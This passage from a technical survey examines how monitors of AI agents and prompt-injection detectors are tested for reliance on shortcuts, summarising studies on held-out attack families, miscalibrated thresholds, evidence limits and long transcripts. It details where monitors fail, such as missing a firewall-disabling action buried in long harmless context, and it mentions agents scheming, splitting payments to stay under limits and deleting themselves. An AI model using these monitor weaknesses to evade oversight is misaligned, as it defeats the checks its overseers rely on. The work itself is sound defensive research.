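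Kaur offers a way to calculate how much a clean result is worth. Her formula concerns tests for harmful behaviour in models, but it also works for monitors. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a red-team campaign finds a serious weakness if the monitor relies on a shortcut, and $q_0$ the chance that it finds one if the monitor doesn't. When $n$ independent campaigns find nothing, the odds that the monitor relies on a shortcut change by a factor of

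$$\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n.$$

If $q_1$ is 90% and $q_0$ is 10%, one clean campaign divides the odds of a shortcut by nine, so a tester who began at 50% would lower the probability to 10%. With a weak policy, for which $q_1$ is 10% and $q_0$ is 5%, the probability falls only to about 49%. Even twenty clean campaigns with the weak policy are less evidence against a shortcut than one with the strong policy. If a policy defeats every monitor equally often, a clean campaign provides no evidence, because it is just as likely whether or not the monitor relies on a shortcut.

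Estimating $q_1$ requires a positive control, a case where the tester already knows that the weakness exists. The developer could plant a cue in the training data, as Singh did with capital letters, confirm that the monitor relies on it, and count how often the policy finds the weakness without hints. If the policy rarely does, its failure to find weaknesses in another monitor is little evidence that there are none. A high discovery rate would make that evidence stronger, but a planted cue may be easier to find than one that a monitor learned from ordinary data.

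## Does a monitor recognise kinds of attack it was never trained on?

A red-team policy can produce thousands of new transcripts that all use a trick already in the monitor's training data. To test the monitor on an unfamiliar trick, the developer has to keep every example of that trick out of the training data. An attack family is a group of attacks that share a mechanism, a goal or an origin, and it is held out if the developer used none of those attacks in training or tuning.

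Suppose a developer has four families of misbehaving transcripts: unauthorised deletion, leaked passwords, payments split to stay under a limit, and disabled logging. The test then runs as follows:

1. Set aside every logging transcript, including reworded copies and edited versions.
2. Train the monitor on the other three families and on harmless transcripts.
3. Choose the prompt, the training settings and the threshold without using any logging transcript.
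4. Measure the detection rate on the logging attacks, and the false-positive rate on harmless runs from the same systems, such as runs where the agent had permission to change the logging.
5. Start again from the original model with the next family set aside.

Developers can easily break the third rule without noticing. If they lower the monitor's threshold because it missed some logging attacks, they have tuned the monitor on that family of attacks, even though the training data contained no transcripts of them.

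The detection rate also needs a baseline. Suppose the monitor catches 61% of the logging attacks, while a second monitor, trained on all four families, catches 92% of logging attacks left out of its training set. Some of the 31-point drop may come from having less training data. To check, the developer trains a third monitor on all four families but removes enough non-logging transcripts to match the first monitor's total. If the third monitor catches 90% of them, the smaller training set explains about 2 points of the drop and the missing family about 29.

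### Three ways to group attacks

The same transcript belongs to a dataset, uses a mechanism and takes place in an environment. Each grouping exposes a different kind of shortcut:

| Grouping | What is new to the monitor | Shortcut it exposes | Shortcut that can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | One collection of transcripts | Templates, formats and style of the other collections | Cues that several collections share |
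| Mechanism | One way of misbehaving, such as splitting payments | Phrases and commands tied to the known mechanisms | Cues from a common generator or format |
| Environment | One set of tools and tasks, such as a bank | Tool names, file names and topics | Cues tied to the mechanism |

If one model wrote all four families and always made the misbehaving agent apologise, a monitor could catch the logging attacks by looking for apologies. Holding out everything that model wrote would reveal this shortcut, but holding out only the mechanism would not.

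### Leaving out whole datasets

Published detectors of malicious prompts often have an AUROC above 0.99 on new samples from their training datasets. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much of that performance carries over to unfamiliar datasets. Fomin works for Zenity, a security vendor, which could benefit from doubts about existing detectors, but he has published his code and doesn't claim to have a solution.

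He collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The prompts included harmless emails and questions, harmful requests, jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety rules), injected instructions and attempts to extract a password. His detectors were probes of a language model's activations. He first tested them by ordinary cross-validation, which shuffles all the data, splits it into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. The probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 on this test.

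When he held out one whole dataset at a time, the AUROC was 0.912, meaning the probe ranked 8.8% of malicious-harmless pairs wrongly, up from 0.4%. The increase was 8.4 points for this model, 8.0 for Gemma 3 27B, 15.4 for Qwen 3.5 4B and 16.5 for Qwen 3.5 2B (16.9 according to the published AUROCs).

Results for individual datasets varied much more. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another, though the two tests used different samples of each dataset. The probe on Llama caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset where instructions are hidden in tool results, while the probe on Qwen 3.5 2B caught none of them.

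Part of the AUROC gap may come from pooling scores across different probes. Many of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so AUROC can't be calculated on them individually. Fomin instead pooled the scores from all the rounds, each of which used a newly trained probe. If one probe generally gives higher scores than another, the pooled ranking gets worse even if each probe separates attacks from harmless prompts well.

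The one-sided datasets also make a shortcut easy to learn, because recognising a prompt's source is enough to know its label. Fomin merged two similar datasets for the test, and 11 of the resulting 17 were one-sided. A separate classifier using features extracted from the activations identified a prompt's source dataset with 96.6% accuracy, compared with about 5.6% for guessing. A classifier using the raw activations, as the main probe did, reached 89.1%. Information about the source was therefore available to the probe, but these results don't show that the probe used it.

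Fomin argues that one-sided datasets don't explain the gap, because it was 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt. But the probes he tested on those five were trained largely on one-sided datasets, where they could have learned to rely on a prompt's source.

He also held out whole categories of attack. Accuracy on harmful requests was 71.1% when he held out one dataset and 44.6% when he held out the whole category. That category has two datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, whose prompts produce similar activations, so training on one evidently helped with the other. For jailbreaks and injected instructions, removing the rest of the category lowered accuracy by only about a point. Accuracy on one set of injected emails rose by 9.9 points when he also removed the other injection datasets. Training on other attacks in a category therefore doesn't necessarily help a detector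 recognise a new dataset from that category.

### The retention measure

To find out which features depended on a single dataset, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally each feature stands for one concept. A linear probe gives each feature $j$ a weight $w_j$, and its retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j},$$

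where $w_j^{(-i)}$ is the feature's weight after retraining without dataset $i$. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe. Without the first dataset its weight is 1.9, without the second it is 2.1, and without the third it falls to 0.2. The ratios are 0.95, 1.05 and 0.1, so its retention is 0.1.

Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 met this definition for Llama and 22 for Gemma. The count depends heavily on the cut-off, ranging for Llama from 7 features at 0.3 to 28 at 0.7.

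Low retention shows that a feature's weight depends on one dataset, but the feature may still be legitimate evidence. For example, if only one dataset contains instructions hidden in tool results, a feature that detects them will lose its weight when that dataset is removed, even though a monitor should look for such instructions. An accidental cue that occurs in several datasets can have high retention, because the remaining datasets keep its weight up when one is removed.

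Removing the 14 features from the Llama probe changed its average AUROC on held-out mixed datasets by only 0.1 points. Other features made up for the loss, so Fomin doesn't claim that these shortcuts caused the gap.

He then tried seven standard remedies. Five changed the training, either by reweighting or rebalancing datasets, categories or classes, or by penalising the probe for using information that identifies the dataset. The other two removed that information directly. None came close to closing the gap, with overall changes between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The worst result came from deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best predicted the source dataset. This raised performance on the injected emails by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. Deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect. Some of the information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to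 help the probe recognise attacks, so a developer can't simply remove it. Fomin did not search every setting of these methods, and better versions may exist.

### A near-perfect score on held-out families

In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) report a very different result. Their detector, AdvGuard, looks for users who try to extract an application's system prompt, the hidden instructions from its developer. In each of four rounds, they held out one attack family from training and validation. The detector caught an average of 99.98% of the unfamiliar attacks and raised no false alarms.

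The four families each generate queries in a different way: repeated rewording, optimisation, an agent trained through reinforcement learning, or random mutation. AdvGuard links each query to the most similar earlier one if the two are similar enough, and the classifier in this test receives only the strength and pattern of these links, not the queries themselves. All four methods tend to produce many variations on one request, so the classifier may receive nearly the same input from families that look different to a reader.

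Another result in the study supports this explanation. In three tests with ordinary conversations, a simple filter for unusually large totals of similarity caught almost every attack, and the classifier mainly reduced false alarms. A harder test would hold out a family of attacks whose queries have little in common. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that iterative attacks need not use similar queries and that stylistic variety could make their detector less sensitive.

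The harmless prompts were also fairly easy, because those used for training and testing came from the same pool. When Nayan and colleagues mixed attacks into streams of harmless queries, without holding out any family, the detector caught between 91.14% and 100% of attacks and flagged up to 3.4% of harmless queries. The two tests differ in more than the choice of attacks, so these figures aren't directly comparable, but it would be surprising if unfamiliar attacks were really easier to catch than familiar ones.

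AdvGuard's 99.98% score is good evidence that it does not depend on the exact wording of known attacks, but much weaker evidence about attacks that leave a different pattern of similarity. A developer can check whether the attack families differ enough by training a very simple classifier on the same inputs. If it also scores nearly 100% on every held-out family, the families share an obvious feature, and the developer must decide whether that feature is evidence of misbehaviour or an accident of how the data was collected.

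### When the threshold no longer fits

A lower detection rate on a new family of attacks can mean that the monitor no longer separates attacks from harmless transcripts, or that its scores have shifted and the old threshold is in the wrong place. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) compared these two failures in detectors of prompt injection. For each detector, Biswas set a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless standalone prompts and used it in every other test. He hadn't trained the detectors, so they may have seen the other kinds of attack in training, even though those attacks weren't used to set the threshold.

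The hardest attacks were instructions inside a document that told a model to change its output, for example by translating it or replacing words with emoji. The detector ProtectAI v2 missed 69% of them. Its AUROC, which measures performance across all thresholds, was 0.42, slightly worse than chance. When Biswas reset the threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of the harmless documents, it missed 99% of these attacks.

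Qwen2.5-7B, which Biswas prompted to act as a judge, missed 80% of the same attacks at its original threshold. But its AUROC was 0.91, and it flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents, so there was room to lower the threshold. Biswas concludes that only the threshold was wrong. This may overrate the judge, because he doesn't give its miss rate at a new threshold, and a detector with an AUROC of 0.91 can still miss many attacks when it is allowed to flag only 1% of harmless texts.

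Biswas also measured how confident detectors were when they missed an attack. His severity measure is the average of $1-p$ over the missed attacks, where $p$ is the detector's estimated probability of an attack. It was between 0.99 and 1.00 in every test with enough misses to estimate it. Much of this follows from the low thresholds. One detector had a threshold of 0.004, so $1-p$ was necessarily above 0.996 for every attack it missed. Biswas acknowledges this and reports that the missed attacks had average scores of about 0.001 to 0.007, usually well below the threshold. A rule that sent only borderline cases to a human reviewer would therefore have caught few of them.

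Biswas's calibration results also need careful reading. A detector is calibrated if, for example, 20% of the texts it scores at 0.2 are attacks. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 had a calibration error of only 0.06 on 838 documents, 60 of which contained harmful injections, but 0.91 when Biswas counted only the attacks. The second figure is roughly the average distance between the attacks' scores and 1. A detector that scored every document at 0.07 would be well calibrated overall and still have an error of 0.93 on the attacks. The 0.91 therefore shows that the attacks got low scores, but not that the scores were badly calibrated for that mixture of documents.

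### When the harmless data change

A new family of attacks often comes with new harmless material, which can make a monitor look better or worse than it is. Biswas first trained his own detector on standalone prompts and applied it to documents. It flagged nearly all of them, with or without an injection. Its detection rate alone would have suggested that it recognised the new attacks almost perfectly, but it had only learned to flag unfamiliar text.

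*PIDS-Bench* reports missed attacks and false alarms separately. It never split prompts derived from the same seed between training and test data, and it fixed the thresholds before the harder tests. When the topic changed to computer code, a detector based on the small language model DistilBERT caught only 43.5% of attacks, though it caught nearly all of them elsewhere. On legal text, a linear classifier based on word counts caught as many attacks as before but flagged 25.2% of harmless prompts. Accuracy would have fallen in both cases without showing which kind of error had increased.

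One detector had an F1 above 0.98 on the ordinary test but flagged about a third of the harmless prompts on security-related topics from public sources. Changing the threshold did not solve this problem. For the three detectors trained for the benchmark, every threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or above gave a false-positive rate above 10% on these prompts, and the lowest rates averaged 23% to 28%. The prompts were chosen to provoke false alarms, so the rates in ordinary use would probably be lower.

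More training on difficult harmless prompts helped only with similar ones. It almost eliminated false alarms on prompts written for the benchmark, but not on those from public sources, even when the developers added more examples. Developers should therefore hold out families of harmless transcripts as well as families of attacks.

Sometimes the labels change too. Biswas began with a public collection of injected instructions and found that many were harmless, such as a request to recommend a book. A detector is arguably right to let these through, so Biswas removed them before calculating the miss rates.

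### From synthetic transcripts to new environments

Those studies tested single prompts, short documents or series of queries. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, tested monitors of agents on new environments. Scheming here means that an agent pursues a harmful goal while deceiving people about what it is doing. Language models produced 2,000 synthetic transcripts, half of them harmless, from a written definition of scheming called a constitution. A single model wrote each whole transcript in one set of 1,000, while in the other set one model played the agent and another simulated its tools.

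The monitors were general-purpose models told to rate how suspicious a transcript was from 1 to 10. They saw the agent's actions but not its private reasoning. Storf and colleagues compared 15 prompts on three models and chose the best combination of prompt and model for each synthetic set. They then tested these monitors on 7,500 transcripts from five other environments, including system administration, banking and email, where agents had used real tools in a sandbox. A program checked whether each hidden side task had succeeded, and the researchers excluded the 49% of side-task runs in which the side task failed.

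They measured the area under the curve only for false-positive rates up to 20%, because a monitor that raises more false alarms would be impractical. On their scale, a perfect monitor scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.1. The two selected monitors scored 0.853 and 0.866, so prompts chosen using synthetic transcripts worked reasonably well in environments that weren't used to choose them.

Further tuning helped little. Storf and colleagues edited the best prompts by hand after studying the errors, and also used programs to rewrite them. Only hand-editing on one of the synthetic sets clearly improved results on the test transcripts. Otherwise the results stayed about the same or got worse. They call this overfitting and suggest, from reading the failures, that the longer prompts had come to rely on peculiarities of the synthetic data. Fine-tuning an open model, Kimi K2.6, also did not improve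 significantly on choosing a good prompt.

To test whether the remaining errors came from the difference between synthetic and real tool use, Storf and colleagues tuned another monitor on 1,000 separate transcripts from the test environments. It scored 0.81, no better than the monitors tuned on synthetic transcripts. The test transcripts may be hard to judge from actions alone, in which case more familiar training data would not help much. However, this check used only some of the environments and a single round of hand-editing, so it doesn't rule out a larger benefit from better tuning.

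The environments weren't used in tuning, but the models may have seen related material in their original training, since the monitors were based on commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some of the environments are public. An outside tester working with a commercial model can exclude a family when writing the prompt and setting the threshold, but usually can't establish that the model has never seen it.

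### Using a held-out family more than once

Each time a developer uses results on a held-out family to make a decision about the monitor, that family becomes a less independent test. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a monitor on 100 held-out attacks, and every version has a true detection rate of 70%. The measured rates will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 79% on average, although it is no better than the rest. Similar versions tend to miss the same attacks, so the best score is usually inflated by less than this. But the score can rise much more if the developer also reads the missed transcripts and adds a sentence about them to the monitor's prompt, because the monitor then has information about that family.

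For Gemma and the two Qwen models, Fomin chose which layer of activations to read by comparing accuracy on the held-out datasets, which made those datasets less independent as tests. On Llama, where he used the last layer by default, accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 82.3% across seven combinations of layer and position. The held-out AUROCs for the other three models are therefore probably somewhat too high, which would make their gaps too small.

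A developer with eight families of attacks could use five for development, holding out one at a time while choosing the prompt, training method and threshold. The other three stay unused until those choices are final. If the monitor then fails on one of those three and the developer changes the monitor in response, that family becomes development data, and testing the new version requires a family that nobody has used yet.

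## When does a failed test show a shortcut rather than missing ability or missing evidence?

Suppose a monitor clears Tuesday's run, in which the agent deleted old files although the user had only asked how much space they took up. The monitor may have followed a cue, such as the matter-of-fact tone of the closing report. But the transcript may also have left out the user's request, or the monitor may be too weak to connect the request with the command. The prompt may never mention permission. The transcript may be so long that the monitor overlooks the request. Or the label may be wrong, because the user gave permission in an earlier conversation and the monitor's verdict was correct. Each explanation calls for a different control:

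| Possible cause | Control | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The transcript lacks the evidence | Add the missing fact | Competent readers do no better than chance until they get the fact |
| The monitor lacks the ability | Give a stronger monitor the same transcript and instructions | Only the stronger monitor succeeds, even when the prompt names the check |
| Nobody told the monitor what to check | Name the check in the prompt | The same monitor now succeeds |
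| The transcript is too long | Remove harmless steps that don't affect the verdict | The same monitor succeeds on the short version |
| The label is wrong | Have people relabel the transcript without seeing the old label | The new label agrees with the monitor |
| The monitor followed a cue | Change the cue but not the correct verdict | The monitor's verdict changes with the cue |

A failed test can have more than one of these causes. A monitor that normally looks for the word "anyway" may start comparing the request with the command once its prompt mentions permission. The new prompt then corrects the verdict, but the monitor still relied on a shortcut under the old one. To detect that shortcut, the tester has to keep the old prompt and edit that word.

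A monitor sometimes fails a test by refusing to give a verdict. In the banking transcripts of Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, an agent splits a forbidden payment into smaller ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, working as an ordinary monitor, refused to assess any of these cases below 40,000 tokens, apparently because it took the task as a request for help with money laundering. A tester should count refusals separately from wrong verdicts.

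### How much can one transcript reveal?

No monitor can make up for evidence missing from its input. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, September 2026), a single-author preprint, uses a formula for the highest balanced accuracy any monitor could reach. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless transcripts the monitor correctly passes, so guessing gives 50%.

The limit depends on how much the harmless and violating transcripts differ, as measured by total-variation distance. This is the largest difference, across all groups of possible transcripts, between the chance that a harmless run produces a transcript in the group and the chance that a violating run does. It is 0 if both kinds of run produce each transcript equally often, and 1 if no transcript could come from both.

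Suppose a monitor sees only the agent's closing report, which takes one of three forms. Harmless runs end with "Done" in 60% of cases, a file count in 30% and an apology in 10%. Violating runs end with "Done" in 30% of cases, a file count in 30% and an apology in 40%. The share of apologies differs by 30 percentage points, and no other group of reports differs by more, so the total variation distance is 0.3. A monitor that flags every apology catches 40% of the violations and passes 90% of the harmless runs. Its balanced accuracy is 65%, the highest that any monitor can reach from these reports alone.

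The general proof is short. Let $P_0$ and $P_1$ be the distributions of harmless and violating transcripts, and let $A$ be the set of transcripts that the monitor passes. It correctly passes a share $P_0(A)$ of the harmless ones and correctly flags a share $1-P_1(A)$ of the others, so

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac12\big[P_0(A) + 1 - P_1(A)\big] = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\big[P_0(A)-P_1(A)\big] \le \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1).$$

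The last step holds because the distance, TV, is by definition the largest value that $P_0(A)-P_1(A)$ can take. A monitor reaches the limit if it flags exactly the transcripts that violating runs produce more often than harmless ones. The inequality is a classical result, as Xu acknowledges, but Xu puts it to a new use, measuring how far real monitors fall short of the limit. Xu calls this difference the oversight gap.

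The distance reflects accidental cues as well as legitimate evidence. If every violating transcript in a collection contains "anyway" and no harmless one does, the distance is 1 even if all the transcripts leave out the user's request. A high limit therefore shows that something in the text predicts the label, but it may be an accidental cue.

### Nine monitors and a 20-line program

Xu built a test in which the distance was known exactly. A customer of an online service asks for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the assistant states a value. It commits a violation if it states another customer's value. Each of 40 kinds of detail has a pool of four equally plausible values. A random draw picks two of them, and a coin flip decides which belongs to the customer. Leaked and correct values therefore look alike, and the distance is 0. In other versions, a share $\lambda$ of the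 leaks come from the pool for a different kind of detail, so the assistant might give the blood type "O+" as a delivery address. The pools don't overlap, so the distance equals $\lambda$.

At a distance of 0, nine language-model monitors all scored about 50%, the best possible score. At a distance of 1, a 20-line program that checked whether the value belonged to the right pool scored 100%. The monitors averaged 60.9%, and the best reached 70%. Some gave nearly every transcript the same verdict. A monitor that does this performs badly, but it isn't following a cue in the transcript.

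Xu then added an instruction to check whether the value was the right kind for the requested field. Among the seven models tested both ways, the average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, which closed 61% of the gap to 100%. At a distance of 0, where the transcript contains no evidence, the average stayed at chance (50.3% before and 49.2% after). A rise there would have shown that the test itself contained a clue. The remaining 16.2 points are unexplained and could reflect missing ability.

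The program had the advantage of knowing every value in each pool. To test how much such knowledge matters, Xu built another version in which the leaked value was always one particular member of the correct pool. The distance was again 1, since anyone who knew that value could spot every leak. The monitors didn't know it and scored 49.8%. They had evidence they couldn't have recognised, whereas noticing a blood type in place of an address takes only ordinary knowledge.

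Xu concludes that capability mostly doesn't explain the shortfall, partly because the rank correlation between a model's capability and its gap was only 0.15 (p = 0.71). This is weak evidence because only nine models were tested, and a rough 95% interval of about −0.6 to 0.75 leaves room for a strong relationship in either direction. The models also had at most 40 tokens for a verdict, which left no room for written reasoning. The effect of the extra instruction doesn't rule out missing ability either, because a stronger model might have worked out the check without it. The most capable models tested were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since overtaken, so the results may not hold for the monitors of late 2026.

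### Supplying the evidence and the rule separately

When one transcript contains no evidence, a second run can provide it. The tester repeats the request with a different customer's data elsewhere on the system. If the assistant's answer changes, it depended on data that it should not have used. Xu tested whether monitors needed this second run, a rule for comparing the two, or both:

| What the monitor received | Without the rule | With the rule |
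|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| The transcript and an actual second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The transcript and the customer's true value | 68.2% | 100% |

The last row covers only six models. The 50.4% result comes from asking the monitors to imagine the second run and apply the rule to it. Thinking more about the same transcript did not make up for the missing evidence. The monitors usually repeated the value they had already seen, so the imagined value matched the real one in 1.2% of cases, compared with 25% for random guessing.

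When Xu gave monitors the option "cannot verify" on undecidable cases, they chose it only 12.6% of the time, so asking a monitor whether it has enough evidence is a poor way to find out.

Telling a monitor what to compare can also create a blind spot. A rule that compared only the requested value caught 99.7% of leaks in that value, but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the response. A rule that compared the whole response caught 90.4% of those other leaks, but wrongly flagged 75.7% of harmless responses because wording varies between runs. Two runs can agree by chance, so with four possible values, comparing the requested value across two runs can score at most 87.5%. The monitors scored 88.4% with two runs, which is within sampling error of that limit, and 99.3% with four runs.

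The benefit of the second run and the rule varied by task and by model. Xu repeated the experiment with sycophancy, where an assistant agrees with whatever opinion the user has expressed, and reversed that opinion in the second run. Monitors with both runs and the rule averaged 83.9%, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%. For GPT-4o, adding the rule lowered the score from 99% to 89%. If a monitor still fails after a tester names the check, the wording of the instruction may be the cause, so it is worth trying several wordings. The original pattern held for responses produced by a real server bug, although the preprint's main text gives 92.6% for the second run with the rule and its appendix gives 91.1%.

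### A test set that two AI judges approved

In the first version of the test, each kind of detail had one hand-written pair of values, the customer's own and another customer's. Two leading language models reviewed all 40 pairs and agreed that nobody could recognise a leak from a single transcript.

A simple count showed that they were wrong. In 28 of the pairs, one value was clearly larger, later or of a higher tier than the other. If the pairs were unbiased, the other customer's value should have been higher in about half of these, but it was higher in 25. By a sign test, the chance of fair coin flips giving a result at least this lopsided is about 1 in 37,000. A monitor could therefore beat chance by treating high values as suspicious.

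At least some monitors seem to have exploited the flaw. When Xu gave them the customer's true value but no rule, they scored 90% on the flawed pairs and 68.2% on the repaired ones. The flaw lowered another monitor's scores, which were 50% under every condition on the flawed pairs and reached 79% on the repaired ones. Xu had to withdraw three findings.

The sign test could detect this bias only because someone thought to compare the values' sizes. Deciding by coin flip which value belongs to the customer is safer, because it makes every property of the values equally common among correct answers and leaks.

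### Comparison with a word-frequency classifier

Many cues have no natural order, so a sign test won't find them. A cue-only baseline, which is a classifier given only suspected cues, can find some of them, just as a classifier given only length and punctuation can reveal traces of editing. A common version uses TF-IDF, which gives a word more weight the more often it occurs in a transcript and the fewer other transcripts contain it. A simple statistical model then learns which words predict misbehaviour. This baseline ignores word order, so it can't connect a user's request with a command ten steps later.

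If this classifier is right on 87% of the test transcripts and the monitor on 88%, the test can't show whether the monitor understands permission or relies on words, because two methods can reach similar scores in different ways. The transcripts that the classifier gets wrong are more informative. Suppose there are 130 of them among 1,000. A monitor that scores 88% overall could be right on 110 of those or on only 20. If it is right on 110, it must be using something besides the classifier's word weights. If it is right on only 20, the two probably share cues.

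The tester can also build a harder test starting from the 130 transcripts, since familiar words don't reliably indicate the correct verdict in them. Measuring contrast consistency on pairs with nearly the same vocabulary has a similar effect. The tester should also try the classifier on data from a new source, because some of the words it relies on may merely identify the dataset.

### Nine tasks about a model's reasoning

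Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues made this kind of comparison in 2026 with nine tasks about the written reasoning of language models. They tested GPT-5.2 as a prompted monitor against word-frequency classifiers and several kinds of probe, on both familiar and unfamiliar data. On six of the tasks, the best trained method, counting probes, beat the best prompted monitor. Averaged over the seven main tasks, every trained method, including the word-frequency classifier, also scored higher on unfamiliar data than any version of the monitor, but seven tasks are too few for a firm ranking.

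The largest differences came from a task in which each method read part of Qwen3-32B's reasoning and predicted whether the reasoning would end within 100 tokens. To get reliable labels, Ivanova and colleagues had the model continue each test extract 50 times and kept only the extracts for which at least 45 continuations agreed. They also balanced the extracts by length, because longer reasoning is more likely to be near its end.

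GPT-5.2 answered "yes" to every test extract when it had seen a few examples and had to give a plain yes or no, although only half the extracts were about to finish. The word-frequency classifier did much better on the same text, so the text contained evidence. The monitor may have reacted to a cue, since every extract ended just before Qwen stated an answer, where reasoning looks finished. Extracts that end elsewhere would test this. For now, the result shows a strong bias towards "yes" that several rounds of prompt changes didn't remove.

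On another task, the methods had to decide whether Qwen had followed a hint from "a Stanford professor" or reached the same answer independently. In an early version, some hints were wrong, and monitors reached an AUROC above 0.96, often just by checking whether Qwen's answer was correct. Ivanova and colleagues removed this shortcut by making every hint correct.

The score for the new version is the detection rate multiplied by the share of negative cases correctly passed, with a small adjustment. Guessing scores 0.25. On familiar topics, the prompted monitors scored 0.77 and the word-frequency classifier 0.65. On questions about everyday physical tasks, the monitor without examples fell to 0.46 and the classifier to 0.40. The monitor's lead over the classifier therefore halved, from 0.12 to 0.06. Testing only on familiar topics would have made that lead look like evidence of understanding.

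A baseline can use signals other than words. In the sycophancy task, the methods had to judge whether Qwen agreed with a user only because the user had stated an opinion. A classifier that saw only how uncertain Qwen was during its reasoning had an AUROC of 0.83, about as good as the best methods. A monitor that does well on this task may therefore be detecting uncertainty rather than sycophancy.

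Low scores on these tasks also had other causes. On the task of predicting whether Gemma 3 27B would issue a command to delete itself, the prompted monitors that gave scores ranked the cases about as well as the probes did. The monitors' results were worse mainly because their thresholds were poorly placed.

The trained methods also had far more data. For the task on finishing, they learned from 46,160 extracts, while the monitor saw at most a handful of examples. It would be fairer to compare them with a monitor trained on the same extracts. Ivanova and colleagues don't claim that word counts or probes are better than language models for monitoring.

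### The same action in a longer transcript

Transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, but benchmarks for monitors rarely go beyond 100,000. In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger added 800,000 tokens of harmless work to the start of transcripts in which an agent maliciously disables a firewall. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the dangerous action 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts. The action and the instructions were the same in both versions, and the monitors caught the action more often in the short one, so neither missing evidence nor an unclear prompt can explain the extra misses.

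The monitors also had the most trouble finding actions in the middle of their input. The detection rate of a monitor that didn't reason first fell to 5% when the firewall transcript had 500,000 harmless tokens before it and 100,000 after it. The rate for Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning fell much less. Martin and Roger adjusted the prompts so that each monitor flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts, but they didn't measure these rates precisely, so comparisons of one monitor at different lengths are more reliable than comparisons between monitors.

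The monitors identified an obvious attack when the transcript was cut off just after it. Reminders after each tool call also helped with obvious attacks, but not with the firewall cases when there were 300,000 tokens of harmless work on either side. Long stretches of harmless work might also act as a cue that the agent is trustworthy. A tester could check this by replacing the work with equally long documents that reveal nothing about the agent's conduct. If detection recovers, the content of the padding matters as well as its length.

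The effect of length varies between monitors. In Xu's longer transcripts, two of seven monitors lost up to 39 points between 2 and 64 turns, even with a second run and the comparison rule, while the other five held steady or improved. The two that declined had 24 billion and 72 billion parameters. Agents doing other work may have similar trouble. In *How Agent Skills Fail under Long Contexts* (2026), an agent based on GPT-5.4-mini passed 8 of 10 code audits with about 11,000 characters of context and 3 of 10 with about 299,000. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.07).

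Comparing long and short transcripts does not always isolate the effect of length. In the longest split-payment transcripts from Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, only about 6% of the text was inserted. The rest came from the source runs, so the long and short transcripts for that violation probably differ in more than padding.

The same study suggests a case of missing ability. Claude Haiku 3.5, the weakest of its seven models, gained little on the harder violations even when it judged only a short ledger of facts. But Haiku also had to extract those facts from the full transcript, so it may have missed them. Giving it a correct ledger written by a stronger model would show whether its judgement was at fault.

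### Looking for the shortcut inside a model

With all of these controls, we infer a monitor's method from its verdicts. Researchers can instead train a probe to detect a cue in the monitor's activations, but finding the cue there doesn't show that the monitor uses it. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) also explains that a flexible enough probe can learn almost any task from activations that preserve the input, so its accuracy may reflect what the probe itself learned. The paper recommends probes that do well on the real task and badly on a control task unrelated to the property of interest.

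Singh tried to measure reliance on a cue in models of about a billion parameters, the ones he had trained with capital letters or speaker labels as cues. At each layer he trained one probe to predict the correct label and another to detect the cue. If $w_c$ and $w_s$ are the two probes' weights, his measure is

$$\frac{|w_c \cdot w_s|}{\lVert w_c\rVert\,\lVert w_s\rVert}.$$

It is 0 when the two directions are perpendicular and 1 when they lie along the same line. The idea is that a cue influences the verdict more when its direction is closely aligned with the one that separates the labels.

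When capital letters marked the negative sentences, the measure ended at 0.28 for Llama and 0.23 for Gemma. With speaker labels, it was below 0.01 for both models, although a probe could still easily identify the speaker from the activations. Singh then added a training penalty for overlap. With capital letters as the cue, accuracy on unaltered sentences rose from 69.6% to 79.6% for Llama and from 61.2% to 71.2% for Gemma. With speaker labels, the penalty made no meaningful difference.

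The penalty also helped with a cue that occurs naturally. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, models can rely on how many words the two share. Accuracy on balanced data rose from 80.2% to 90.2% for Llama and from 81.3% to 91.3% for Gemma. Oddly, all four gains are exactly 10.0 points, and with only one random seed, we can't tell how much they would vary with other seeds.

A low value also didn't mean that a cue was harmless. In Singh's main experiments, Llama was about 30 points less accurate when the speaker labels were missing than when they matched the sentiment, compared with a gap of about 15 points for shared words. The comparison isn't exact, because Llama's near-zero value for speaker labels comes from separate runs with more training data. Still, a developer who finds little overlap in a monitor should also change the cue in real transcripts and check whether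 the verdicts change.

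## How should monitors of different sizes be compared on these tests?

Suppose a developer tests two monitors, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 32 billion, on transcripts of misbehavior before and after an editor removes "anyway" and similar words. The small monitor's detection rate falls from 80% to 60%, and the large one's from 95% to 80%. These figures don't show which monitor relies more on the words. The monitors may differ in more than size, their thresholds may not be comparable, and which fall is larger depends on how it is measured.

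### What to keep the same

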